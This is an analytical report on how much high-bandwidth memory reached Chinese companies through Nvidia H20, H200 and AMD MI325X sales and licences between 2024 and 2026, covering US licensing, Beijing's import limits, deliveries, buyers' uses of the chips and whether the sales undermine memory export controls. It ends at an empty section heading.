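Chinese companies have received far more HBM in H20s than in H200s. Nvidia sold them roughly 1.4 million H20s, containing about 135 million GB of HBM, before the April 2025 licence requirement. BIS later licensed H200s and AMD chips that would carry about 159 million GB. By late October 2026, Nvidia had probably delivered only about 12 million GB of that, partly because Beijing restricts imports too.

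News reports often confuse how many chips exporters ask BIS to license, how many BIS licenses, how many Nvidia ships and how many China allows into the mainland. They also count chips rather than memory, which understates AMD's share because its MI325X has almost twice as much memory as an H200. The totals below exclude smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| | H20, 2024 to 2025 | H200 and MI325X, December 2025 to November 2026 |
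|---|---|---|
| Requested | Sales lost after April 2025: 84–101 million GB | 3.4 million chips, 480–870 million GB |
| Licensed | No licence needed until April 2025 | 879,868 chips, about 159 million GB |
| Shipped by Nvidia | About 1.4 million chips, 133–140 million GB | 80,000–89,000 chips, 11–13 million GB, if all were H200s |
| Admitted to the mainland | Probably nearly all of those shipped | About 10,000 H200s (1.4 million GB) for each of several firms |

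### The H20s

Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited in Ferreira's *TSMC Secures 300,000 H20 AI Chip Order*.

1,000,000 × 96 GB = 96 million GB

The estimate of a million H20s is plausible given Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong, which Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* puts at $17.1 billion for 2024. At the reported price of $10,000 to $12,000 each, a million H20s would have brought in $10 billion to $12 billion of that.

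ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian summary of Reuters reporting, gives a much higher price of about 1.2 million yuan ($172,000) for a module with eight H20s, or $21,500 per chip. At that price, a million H20s would have cost more than Nvidia's total sales in China that year. The module price probably includes other parts or a dealer's margin, so the lower price is better for estimating how many chips were sold.

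Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion of H20s in 2025 before the licence requirement took effect. At $10,000 to $12,000 each, that is 383,000 to 460,000 chips, containing 37 to 44 million GB of high-bandwidth memory. Beijing did not begin discouraging H20 purchases until that summer, so most of these chips probably reached the mainland.

The two periods together come to 133 to 140 million GB, or more if some of the chips were the 141 GB version. With six stacks on each chip, the H20s contained 8.3 to 8.8 million HBM stacks. That is nearly as many as the 10 million or more loose stacks that Epoch AI thinks Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 memory rule. However, Chinese chipmakers could not put the H20's stacks in their own processors.

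The April 2025 notice stopped a similar amount of memory. At the same prices, Nvidia's $10.5 billion of lost H20 sales would have been 875,000 to 1.05 million chips, with 84 to 101 million GB of memory. In July 2025, when Washington promised to grant licences, Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock. It ordered another 300,000 from TSMC after Huang visited Beijing, Ferreira reports, citing Reuters.

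Nvidia's H20 sales under the August licences came to about $60 million in its financial year, or 5,000 to 6,000 chips with about half a million GB of high-bandwidth memory. That is around 1% of the stock Nvidia held in July. Ferreira had expected Nvidia to sell at least another million H20s by the end of 2026.

### Requests for the H200

Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of December 2025, according to ServerNews. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock and asked TSMC to make more. The stock included 100,000 GH200s, which combine a Hopper chip with an Nvidia central processor. Two million H200s would contain 282 million GB of high-bandwidth memory, twice as much as all the H20s sold up to April 2025.

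Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China (2026) cited the same order figure in a January letter to the Commerce Department. The committee objected that these orders would use scarce HBM3E, which Nvidia also needs for its Blackwell chips.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed H200 imports, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by ServerNews. At Nvidia's asking price of about $27,000 each, that would have bought about 530,000 H200s, though ByteDance may have meant to spend some of the money on chips for data centres abroad.

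Exporters asked BIS to license even more chips. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licence records that BIS normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) gives totals of 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved.

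The requested chips would carry about 480 million GB of memory if all were H200s, or about 870 million GB if all were MI325Xs. These totals are poor measures of real demand because an exporter can easily request a larger quantity. BIS approved about a quarter of the chips. The other 2.5 million may include chips in applications that it refused, sent back or had not yet decided.

### What BIS licensed

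BIS approved 879,868 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The newspaper reports that the records list these orders as "not shipped".

A trade site's copy of the committee's table attributes 579,868 of the chips to Nvidia and 300,000 to AMD. The committee's press release does not divide the total between the two companies, but the two figures add up to it exactly. The Hindustan Times lists three AMD approvals of about 75,000 chips each, and a fourth of the same size would bring AMD's total to about 300,000. The newspaper also names a third company, Semsotai USA, whose chips must be included in one of the two figures if the split is right.

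Nvidia: 579,868 × 141 GB = 81.8 million GB

AMD: 300,000 × 256 GB = 76.8 million GB

AMD has 34% of the licensed chips but 48% of the licensed memory, assuming all its chips are MI325Xs. The Hindustan Times says only that the chips have similar specifications to the H200, and AMD also holds some licences for the MI308, whose memory is unconfirmed.

The table divides the memory among the buyers that the Hindustan Times names. The last row is what remains after subtracting those buyers' memory from the totals.

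| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Memory (million GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 29.8 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 29.8 |
| Didi, a ride-hailing company | 24,780 | 75,000 | 22.7 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed | 10.6 |
| Other buyers | 330,088 | 75,000 | 65.7 |

From the records, the limit of 75,000 chips per buyer appears to have applied to each supplier separately, because ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia and about as many again from AMD. The AMD licences name subsidiaries, Beijing Zitiao Network Technology for ByteDance and Orient Power Holdings for Tencent.

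AMD may not be able to use all its licences. Under the 50% cap in the January rule, it would have to deliver at least 600,000 MI325Xs to US customers before it could ship 300,000 to China.

The committee objected to the approvals because the Defense Department lists some of the buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, as Chinese military companies. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales, presumably as intermediaries.

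### The licensed memory and Huawei's supply

Epoch AI estimates that the licensed American chips would hold 159 million GB of HBM, about 1.7 times the maximum of 96 million GB that Huawei's 2026 output could hold. The Huawei chips with Chinese-made HBM would hold at most 31 million GB, about a fifth of the licensed amount.

The licensed chips would also exceed Huawei's output in computing power, perhaps by a wider margin than in memory. Feith (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee an Institute for Progress estimate in June 2026 that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s during the year. A B300 has a TPP of about 54,000. By that measure the licensed chips equal about 286,000 B300s, or 1.8 to 4.6 times Huawei's estimated output. The institute may have converted between chips differently, so this comparison is rougher than the one for memory.

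BIS issued the licences over several months, while Huawei's 96 million GB is a full year's supply. Nvidia and AMD delivered only a small fraction of the licensed chips. Delivering all of them during 2026 would have more than doubled the HBM in new AI processors available to Chinese companies that year.

### Why Washington's approvals took until spring

The U.S. government caused the first delay. The Commerce Department had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments on each H200 application. Asia Financial's *Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Delayed Again on Security Review*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Commerce had finished its own analysis by early February 2026 but the State Department was pressing for tougher restrictions. Chinese customers were waiting to see the conditions before they ordered.

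David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 24 February that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The department had not yet approved any sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*.

Nvidia's terms gave buyers another reason to wait. According to Asia Financial, the company required full payment when a customer ordered an H200 and did not allow cancellations, refunds or changes. If either government then blocked the delivery, the customer would have lost the money.

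By mid-May about ten companies, including the retailer JD.com, the computer maker Lenovo and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, had US permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia had not yet delivered any chips.

### Beijing's import limits

China had begun to restrict Nvidia's licensed chips the summer before. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors. In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying H20s, especially for government work.

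Officials took a similar approach to the H200. Soon after Trump's December announcement, China's economic planning agency and its industry ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. They asked how many H200s each company wanted and for what purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, which cites The Information. The agencies were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese processors, such as Huawei's Ascend chips. Under one version, according to ServerNews, buyers would have to add a certain number of Chinese chips to each H200 order.

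In mid-January 2026, as the new American rule took effect, Reuters reported that customs officials had told Chinese customs agents that the H200 was not allowed into China. Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing also told companies to pause H200 purchases and later allowed them only in "special circumstances".

Later that month China agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, with the first going to three unnamed internet companies, according to Engadget, again citing Reuters. But people familiar with the approvals told Reuters that officials were still deciding on the conditions, that the permits were very restrictive and that customers were not turning them into orders. In May TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) still attributed the lack of deliveries partly to Beijing's security concerns.

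By July, Beijing was apparently willing to admit fewer chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report that month by The Information that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. The total could be under 200,000 chips. At 141 GB each, 200,000 H200s hold about 28 million GB, a third of the memory in the H200s that BIS had licensed.

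In August China began to issue import licences case by case, and the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the permits require each company to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. He puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, higher than the 75,000 in the American records. If a company could bring in a quarter of 75,000 H200s, it would get about 2.6 million GB of high-bandwidth memory on the mainland.

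The Chinese condition is hard to reconcile with the American rule. BIS still presumes it will deny licences to send H200s to a Chinese firm's data centre abroad, so a buyer cannot simply install the rest of its allowance in Malaysia. Hong Kong is one of the few places that might satisfy both governments. BIS treats it as part of China, but it is a separate customs territory outside the mainland's import controls. That may help explain why so many H200s have reportedly ended up there.

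### Beijing's reasons

Beijing has not publicly explained its reasons for restricting the H200, and the two government bodies that handle the matter did not answer Reuters' questions for the story CNA carried. The accounts come mostly from unnamed people at the companies or close to officials.

Their most common explanation is that the government does not want Chinese companies to depend more on American technology. This worry has a recent basis, since the United States cut off H20 sales in April 2025 with almost no notice. ServerNews reported in December 2025 that officials also feared China's own chip industry would develop more slowly if companies could easily get advanced foreign chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a longer pattern in which China restricts foreign firms' access to its market as its own firms become able to replace them.

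The Information's July report fits that explanation. It said Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference and to reserve the H200s for training, where Chinese chips are furthest behind. Such an import limit protects Huawei's sales while giving AI developers some of the computing power they cannot get at home.

Prices in the unofficial market reflect the cost of the policy. By the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. In December 2025, Nvidia had set a price of about 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip module. The additional parts in a complete server are unlikely to account for most of the difference.

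### What Nvidia delivered

Deliveries had started by mid-July 2026. On 14 July, Kessler of BIS told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents". The South China Morning Post reported that his remark covered mainland China and Hong Kong. "Equivalents" would include AMD's MI325X, so AMD had not delivered many chips either.

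Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, described the shipments as small in early September and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had been close to zero for months. A later Reuters story cited one person who said that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the past few months. Ten thousand H200s hold 1.4 million GB, so even if all ten licensed companies had received that many, the total would be only 14 million GB.

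Nvidia then reported a much larger dollar figure, $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it announced on 17 November. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out that Nvidia did not say how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200.

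If all of it did, the number of chips follows from the price:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 = about 89,000 chips

At the $30,000 price that IAPS assumed, the total would be 80,000 chips. These chips would hold 11 to 13 million GB, about 15% of the memory in Nvidia's licensed H200s and about an eighth of Huawei's supply for the year. The estimate also fits the report of about 10,000 chips for each of several companies, if some of the rest went to smaller buyers or stayed in Hong Kong.

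### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. These would hold 85 million GB of HBM, almost as much as Huawei will have for all of 2026. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16.2 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's reported sales. Nvidia counts Hong Kong with China in its geographical revenue figures, so the China total should include sales to customers in Hong Kong.

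Neither price nor product mix can explain the difference. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s for $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000, less than half the reported price of an H20. Even if every chip had been an H20 at $10,000, the lowest reported price, Nvidia would have sold only 240,000 for $2.4 billion.

The timing of the sales does not help much. Kessler's testimony makes large deliveries before the quarter began in late July unlikely. If Nvidia had made the deliveries after 25 October, it would have had to sell almost $14 billion of chips in about three weeks and leave that revenue out of its forecast for the same quarter.

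The chips may still belong to Nvidia. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so chips in a warehouse waiting for a Chinese import permit could be unsold inventory. The number also matches the 600,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock in December 2025, not counting the GH200s. But Nvidia would have taken a costly risk by putting them in the warehouse. If customs valued 600,000 chips at their sale price, the 25% tariff that Nvidia pays before sending chips on to China would be about $4 billion, more than the company received for all its licensed Hopper sales that quarter. The customs value may be lower than the sale price, which would reduce the tariff.

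Server makers or dealers may own some of the chips instead. Nvidia often sells to companies that build servers, and it could have recorded those sales outside China. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes. But an exporter needs a licence to send an H200 to Hong Kong no matter who owns it, and 600,000 is slightly more than the 579,868 that BIS had licensed for Nvidia by May. Either BIS approved more chips later, some arrived without a licence, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

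The revenue figure is the better guide to what Nvidia has sold to Chinese customers, because the company has to report it accurately to investors. The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people, who may have counted chips that Nvidia set aside for China but never sold. If the stock exists, Beijing could add a large amount of memory to the mainland's supply by approving the imports. Chinese companies could also use some of the chips in Hong Kong without bringing them into the mainland.

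### Nvidia's halt

Kress announced the halt on 17 November, on the call where Nvidia reported the $2.4 billion in sales. She said "we are no longer shipping" these products to China, but did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter also includes no licensed Hopper products. This is weaker evidence, because in August Nvidia had likewise assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the quarter that ended in October, and it then sold $2.4 billion there.

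Several things had changed in the days before. Huang, the best-known advocate of selling to China, had left as chief executive the previous week. BIS tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad on 16 November. Nvidia announced on the day of the call that its board was forming a committee on national security and export controls, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the next chief executive would have to "navigate those waters very carefully", The Straits Times reported. Beijing's refusal to approve large imports could also have been reason enough, since Nvidia gains little by shipping more chips to Hong Kong if they cannot go any further.

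The halt did not cancel the American licences. If Nvidia has shipped about 85,000 H200s, it still has permission to ship nearly 500,000 more, which would contain about 70 million GB of HBM.

Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, but Nvidia has not announced that it will resume shipments. On 25 November, The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reported that his return offered little relief to Chinese AI companies. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told the newspaper that he expected Nvidia to put more effort into compliance to avoid being accused again of being too close to China.

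Chinese companies also have less access to Nvidia's memory abroad. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. New BIS rules require those data centres to get a licence to provide large amounts of computing power. Tencent said the rules could delay the next version of its AI model, and Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for new data centres.

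Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the export rules. At list price, the orders are worth more than $35 billion, over 14 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper chips in its last quarter of shipments. The RTX Pro 5500 presumably uses ordinary graphics memory, as the RTX6000D did, in which case the orders would add no HBM to China's supply.

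## What Chinese buyers use the chips for

Chinese companies seem to have bought the H20 mainly to run AI models, and they want the H200 mainly to train them. Fast memory helps explain the H20's appeal, but price, computing power and a lack of alternatives also drove demand for both chips.

Large buyers rarely disclose how they divide their Nvidia chips between training and inference. Most of the evidence comes from remarks to investors, unnamed people in press reports, and a few engineering papers.

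### The rush for H20s in early 2025

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download the weights. Companies could then offer a strong chatbot without training a model, but they needed chips to run it. In March, Reuters' *Exclusive-China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* linked a surge in H20 demand to companies adopting DeepSeek's models, and reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had significantly increased their orders. The article was about a notice, apparently from the Chinese server maker H3C, warning that its H20 stock was nearly gone. H3C later denied issuing the notice.

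By April the three companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, according to a report by The Information that the Institute for Progress cites. At $12,000 each, that is about 1.3 million chips, more than Nvidia sold in all of 2024. Together they would have the memory bandwidth of about 1.6 million H100s but the computing power of only about 200,000. The buyers would have paid about $80,000 per H100 of computing power, while Nvidia later asked about $27,000 for an H200, which has the same computing power as an H100. The order therefore makes much more sense for inference than for training large models.

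The order does not show that the buyers chose the H20 for its memory. It was the most advanced Nvidia chip they could legally buy, so a company that wanted Nvidia chips for any purpose would probably have ordered it. Some buyers may also have been stocking up, since American officials were already discussing tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China.

Engineering papers are better evidence of actual use. Ant Group ran DeepSeek-R1 on H20 servers, and LMSYS described a service built entirely from H20s. Both teams published measured speeds, so at least some H20s ran inference on large models. The papers do not show what share of all H20s were used this way.

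### What Tencent told investors

Tencent has said more publicly than most buyers. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the company had bought more AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, before R1 came out, to serve increased demand, which it expected to speed up its cloud revenue.

Asked in May 2025 how the new American licence requirement would affect Tencent, its president Martin Lau described how the company allocates its chips (*TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). Advertising and content recommendation come first because they bring immediate returns. Training language models comes next, and he said it "requires higher-end chips". Lau said the larger need for chips is in inference, and he expected it to grow because reasoning models and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, generate far more tokens than a simple chatbot.

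Lau thought Tencent's stockpile would last for a few more generations of model training, partly because smaller clusters had given good results. For inference, he suggested that Tencent could manage with fewer Nvidia chips by improving its software, since doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. It could also use small models for simple jobs and run some of them on Chinese chips or on imports that comply with American rules.

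Lau was speaking to investors a month after the H20 requirement began, so he had a reason to play down the problem. His account still fits the view that Chinese companies need H20s mainly for inference. It gives less support to the idea that they need the H20's memory in particular, because he did not mention memory in his answer and treated inference as the work that other chips could most easily take over.

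### Did Tencent train a model on H20s?

The best-known evidence of training on H20s concerns Hunyuan-Large, a Tencent language model. The Institute for Progress argues that Tencent probably trained it on a cluster large enough to count as a supercomputer under US rules.

Tencent's public code repository for the model mentions H20s as training hardware, and an independent analysis of the training procedure reached the same conclusion. US rules define a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing power (200,000 trillion operations a second) in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. An H20 does 74 trillion of these operations a second, so about 2,700 chips would reach the computing threshold. The institute estimates that a cluster of that size would take up only about 15,300 cubic feet.

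It then estimates how long training would take on 2,700 chips. Hunyuan-Large reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and an H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

3.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,700 × 148 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.8 million seconds, or about 101 days

Chips don't sustain their peak speed throughout a training run, so the institute assumes 40% to 90% of peak, which gives a training time of four to nine months. DeepSeek reported training V3, a model of about the same size, in less than two months. The institute concludes that Tencent probably used more than 2,700 H20s to finish sooner.

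The repository is weak evidence that Tencent did its main training on H20s because, as the institute acknowledges, the instructions there cover only fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, a developer adjusts a model that has already learned from its main body of text, which takes far less computing than the main training. Tencent could have done the main training on older, stronger Nvidia chips and used H20s only for fine-tuning, which would fit Lau's later remark that training needs higher-end chips. Matching the computing power of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would take about 13,700 H20s, roughly five times the supercomputer limit.

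The institute also argues that, to stay under the limit, the three buyers would have had to spread the 1.3 million chips they ordered in 2025 over nearly 500 separate clusters. This is a reasonable argument that they would break the supercomputer rule, but it is weak evidence that the chips were meant for training, because companies also run inference in large data centres.

DeepSeek may have used H20s too. The institute, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, writes that H800s and H20s made up the vast majority of the chips behind V3 and R1. DeepSeek reported using H800s for V3, so any H20s were more likely used for R1 or for research. They could have been used for reinforcement learning, because they can run the inference that generates a model's practice attempts during training.

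### The H200 and training

Press reports about the H200 mostly describe a shortage of chips for training. In July 2026, Feng reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of H200s, and that they would have to explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. Analysts told the newspaper that the aim was to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers developed better products. In August, Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* cited a Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference, while most still train on Nvidia's.

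These accounts agree, but they rest on a few unnamed sources. Several of the articles repeat the same reports by The Information and the Financial Times, so they don't independently confirm them.

Chinese officials wanted the H200 saved for training, so buyers had a strong reason to stress training in their applications. What the government allows is therefore weak evidence of what companies would do if they could choose freely.

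Scarcity also pushes buyers toward training. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland, and a company with so few will probably use them where Chinese chips are furthest behind. If Chinese companies had received the two million H200s they had ordered by the end of 2025, they would probably have run a lot of inference on them as well, because the H200 is much better at it than the H20.

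Ten thousand H200s are enough to train a large language model. James compares such a cluster to those that trained models of the GPT-4 generation, though American laboratories now use more than 100,000 chips. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, 10,000 H200s could repeat V3's training run in less than two weeks.

Training also needs fast memory, as BIS noted when it restricted HBM, so a buyer who wants the H200 for training benefits from its HBM. But training uses the H200's computing power too, which is its main difference from the H20.

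In November 2026, after BIS tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said he expected little effect on the cloud business because it was "primarily running inference". He said Tencent's more efficient models could now run on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Lau said the rules would probably slow the development of Tencent's next model.

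Tencent's shares had fallen after BIS announced the rules, so Mitchell had a reason to reassure investors about the cloud business. Lau's admission is more convincing because it was bad news for the company. Neither remark concerns the H200 directly, since Chinese companies may rent more advanced chips abroad. Mitchell did not name the domestic chips. If they were Huawei chips with HBM, Tencent still relied on fast memory for inference but got it from another supplier.

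### DeepSeek's choice of chips

DeepSeek has tried to replace Nvidia chips for both training and inference, with more success in inference. It trained V3 on H800s and initially served its models on H800s too. According to James, it then tried repeatedly to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend chips for inference.

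James does not explain the failures. Training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, so it is more vulnerable than inference to faulty chips, slow links and immature software. Any of these could have stopped R2's training on Ascend chips. Memory bandwidth alone is an unlikely cause, because the Ascend 910C, like the H20, uses HBM.

In a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gives a different explanation for the company's continued use of Nvidia chips. He says he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and received 16,000. He estimates Huawei's total capacity for the year at about 750,000 chips, shared among all Chinese AI companies, and expects the shortage to last about three years.

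DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, which appeared online in July. The company paused a fundraising round days later, which suggests that the leak was damaging but does not prove that the transcript is genuine. The 750,000 figure is plausible, because Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make about that many chips with HBM in 2026. If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek was willing to train on Huawei chips despite the R2 failures, and supply had become the main obstacle. A shortage of HBM would then be limiting China's training as well as its inference.

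### What buyers pay for

Prices help separate demand for memory from demand for computing power. The table uses the reported prices of three chips that Chinese companies have wanted. One of them, the B30A, is the Blackwell chip that Trump declined to approve. Its figures assume that its reported performance of up to six times the H20's refers to computing power.

| Chip | Price | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth per $1,000 | TPP per $1,000 |
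|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $10,000–12,000 | 4,000 GB/s | 333–400 GB/s | 197–237 |
| B30A | $20,000–24,000 | about 4,000 GB/s | 167–200 GB/s | up to 592–710 |
| H200 | about $27,000 | 4,800 GB/s | 178 GB/s | 586 |

The H20 provides about twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B30A or H200, so a buyer who cared only about bandwidth would choose it. But in September 2025 Chinese companies were hoping that Washington would approve the B30A, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*. By the end of the year they had ordered more than two million H200s. Those orders suggest that they also wanted computing power, since the H200 provides 2.5 to 3 times as much of it per dollar as the H20.

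The comparison has limits. By late 2025 few companies could get H20s, because Nvidia had barely used its licences and Beijing was discouraging purchases. A preference for computing power also does not prove that buyers want to train models, since more computing power speeds up prefill, and decode too when many users share a chip.

The strongest sign that buyers valued the H20's memory came in September 2025, when Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were waiting for their H20 orders but showed little interest in the RTX6000D. Asia Financial described both as inference chips, but the RTX6000D has much slower memory. Buyers also objected to the RTX6000D's price and compared the card with the cheaper grey-market RTX5090. Neither the RTX6000D nor the RTX5090 has HBM, so at least some buyers seem to have been willing to use a card without it if the price was low enough.

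### Nvidia's software

Developers have written much of their AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, so switching to a Chinese chip means adapting and retesting that code. Companies therefore have a reason to keep buying Nvidia chips, regardless of how much memory the chips have.

Few of the reports on Chinese purchases give direct evidence of CUDA's importance. CNA says that Chinese chips do not yet match some of the H200's capabilities, and that the H200 is useful for training "particularly when combined with Nvidia's software", but this is the news agency's description, not a buyer's. American officials have made the stronger claim that software keeps Chinese companies dependent, but they were defending their decision to allow sales.

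Large companies mostly declined the RTX6000D in 2025 even though it runs CUDA, so software alone does not sell a chip. Some companies have also moved part of their training to their own chips. The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba had used its own chips to train smaller models since early 2025, and that Baidu was testing its Kunlun P800 chip on new versions of its Ernie model. Both companies still used Nvidia chips for their most advanced models, according to Asia Financial. Three Alibaba employees said the company's chip could now compete with the H20.

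If the employees are right, the H20 is easier to replace than the H200. But the report does not compare the memory bandwidth of the Alibaba chip and the H20, or specify whether the employees meant training or inference. According to the article, domestic chips also often cost more and perform worse than Nvidia's, which would be reason enough to prefer Nvidia even if switching software cost nothing.

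### The 2026 rush for chips without HBM

Chinese companies changed their minds about cards without high-bandwidth memory in 2026, when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500. The card has 84 GB of GDDR7, the same type of graphics memory as the RTX6000D, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the companies wanted the cards mainly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

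According to specifications seen by Reuters, the RTX Pro 5500 performs about as well as the RTX6000D, which the same companies had rejected. It costs about $11,400, compared with $7,000 for the RTX6000D. Two of the people said the companies changed their minds because computing power was still scarce in October 2026 and their hope in 2025 that Washington would soon allow better chips had faded. Nvidia has since discontinued the RTX6000D, and that chip's market price in China has doubled.

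Nvidia can sell the RTX Pro 5500 without a licence, so the card's memory bandwidth is presumably below the 1,400 GB/s limit reported in April 2025. A buyer would then get at most about 123 GB/s per $1,000, roughly a third of what the H20 offered.

Tansun Technology, a Chinese company that provides computing services for AI, disclosed in an October stock exchange filing that it had agreed to buy 20,000 of the cards. Reports of the large companies' orders come from unnamed sources, and buyers may have inflated those orders because they expected to receive only part of what they requested. Nvidia told some partners that they might get 5% to 10% of their orders.

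The orders show that Chinese companies will run inference on slower memory when they cannot get enough HBM. The companies may still care about speed, since nobody offered them a large supply of H20s at the old price in October 2026, and the H200 permits covered only small numbers of chips, which Beijing wanted them to use for training.

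## Whether the sales are a gap in memory controls

Nvidia's H20 sales were a gap in the memory controls, because no US rule restricted processors by memory bandwidth until April 2025. By contrast, the H200 needs a licence because of its computing power, so BIS could have refused every sale, and its memory reaches China because the government chose to allow it. Huawei cannot easily build the memory from either chip into its own processors.

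### The argument in five steps

The claim that the sales are a gap runs as follows:

1. China cannot make HBM in the quantity its AI companies need.
2. The United States has barred sales of loose HBM to China since December 2024 to keep it scarce there.
3. Licensed processors contain the same kinds of HBM, and the buyer gets the memory with the chip.
4. The buyer can turn that memory into AI output at once by running models on it.
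5. The sales therefore undo part of what BIS wanted the memory rule to achieve.

Few critics make the whole argument. Somala, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, relies on the point about inference and wants Washington to restrict the H20 before Chinese companies accumulate more. The Institute for Progress comes closest to making the whole argument. In April 2025 it noted that BIS controlled loose HBM but not HBM mounted on a chip, and it called controls on such chips "a natural extension" of the existing ones.

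Grunewald and Akula, in AI Frontiers, write that the H200 gives Chinese companies better performance without having to import HBM stacks for domestic chips. They want BIS to act against China's memory industry by putting CXMT on the Entity List, which names foreign firms that American companies cannot supply without a special licence, and by restricting equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining memory dies that makes the stack thinner. They do not ask the government to withdraw its approval of the H200.

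McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the United States bans the H200's HBM3E when a company sells it separately. He objects mainly to the computing power China would gain, and he proposes keeping the chip controls as they were before December 2025.

The shortage of HBM in China is well documented, though its size in any one year is uncertain. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of HBM. That is hard to reconcile with Grunewald and Akula's count of 13 million stockpiled Samsung stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Huawei may have been rationing its stock, or one of the estimates is wrong. Since Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, the shortage is more certain from then on.

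### Huawei's production

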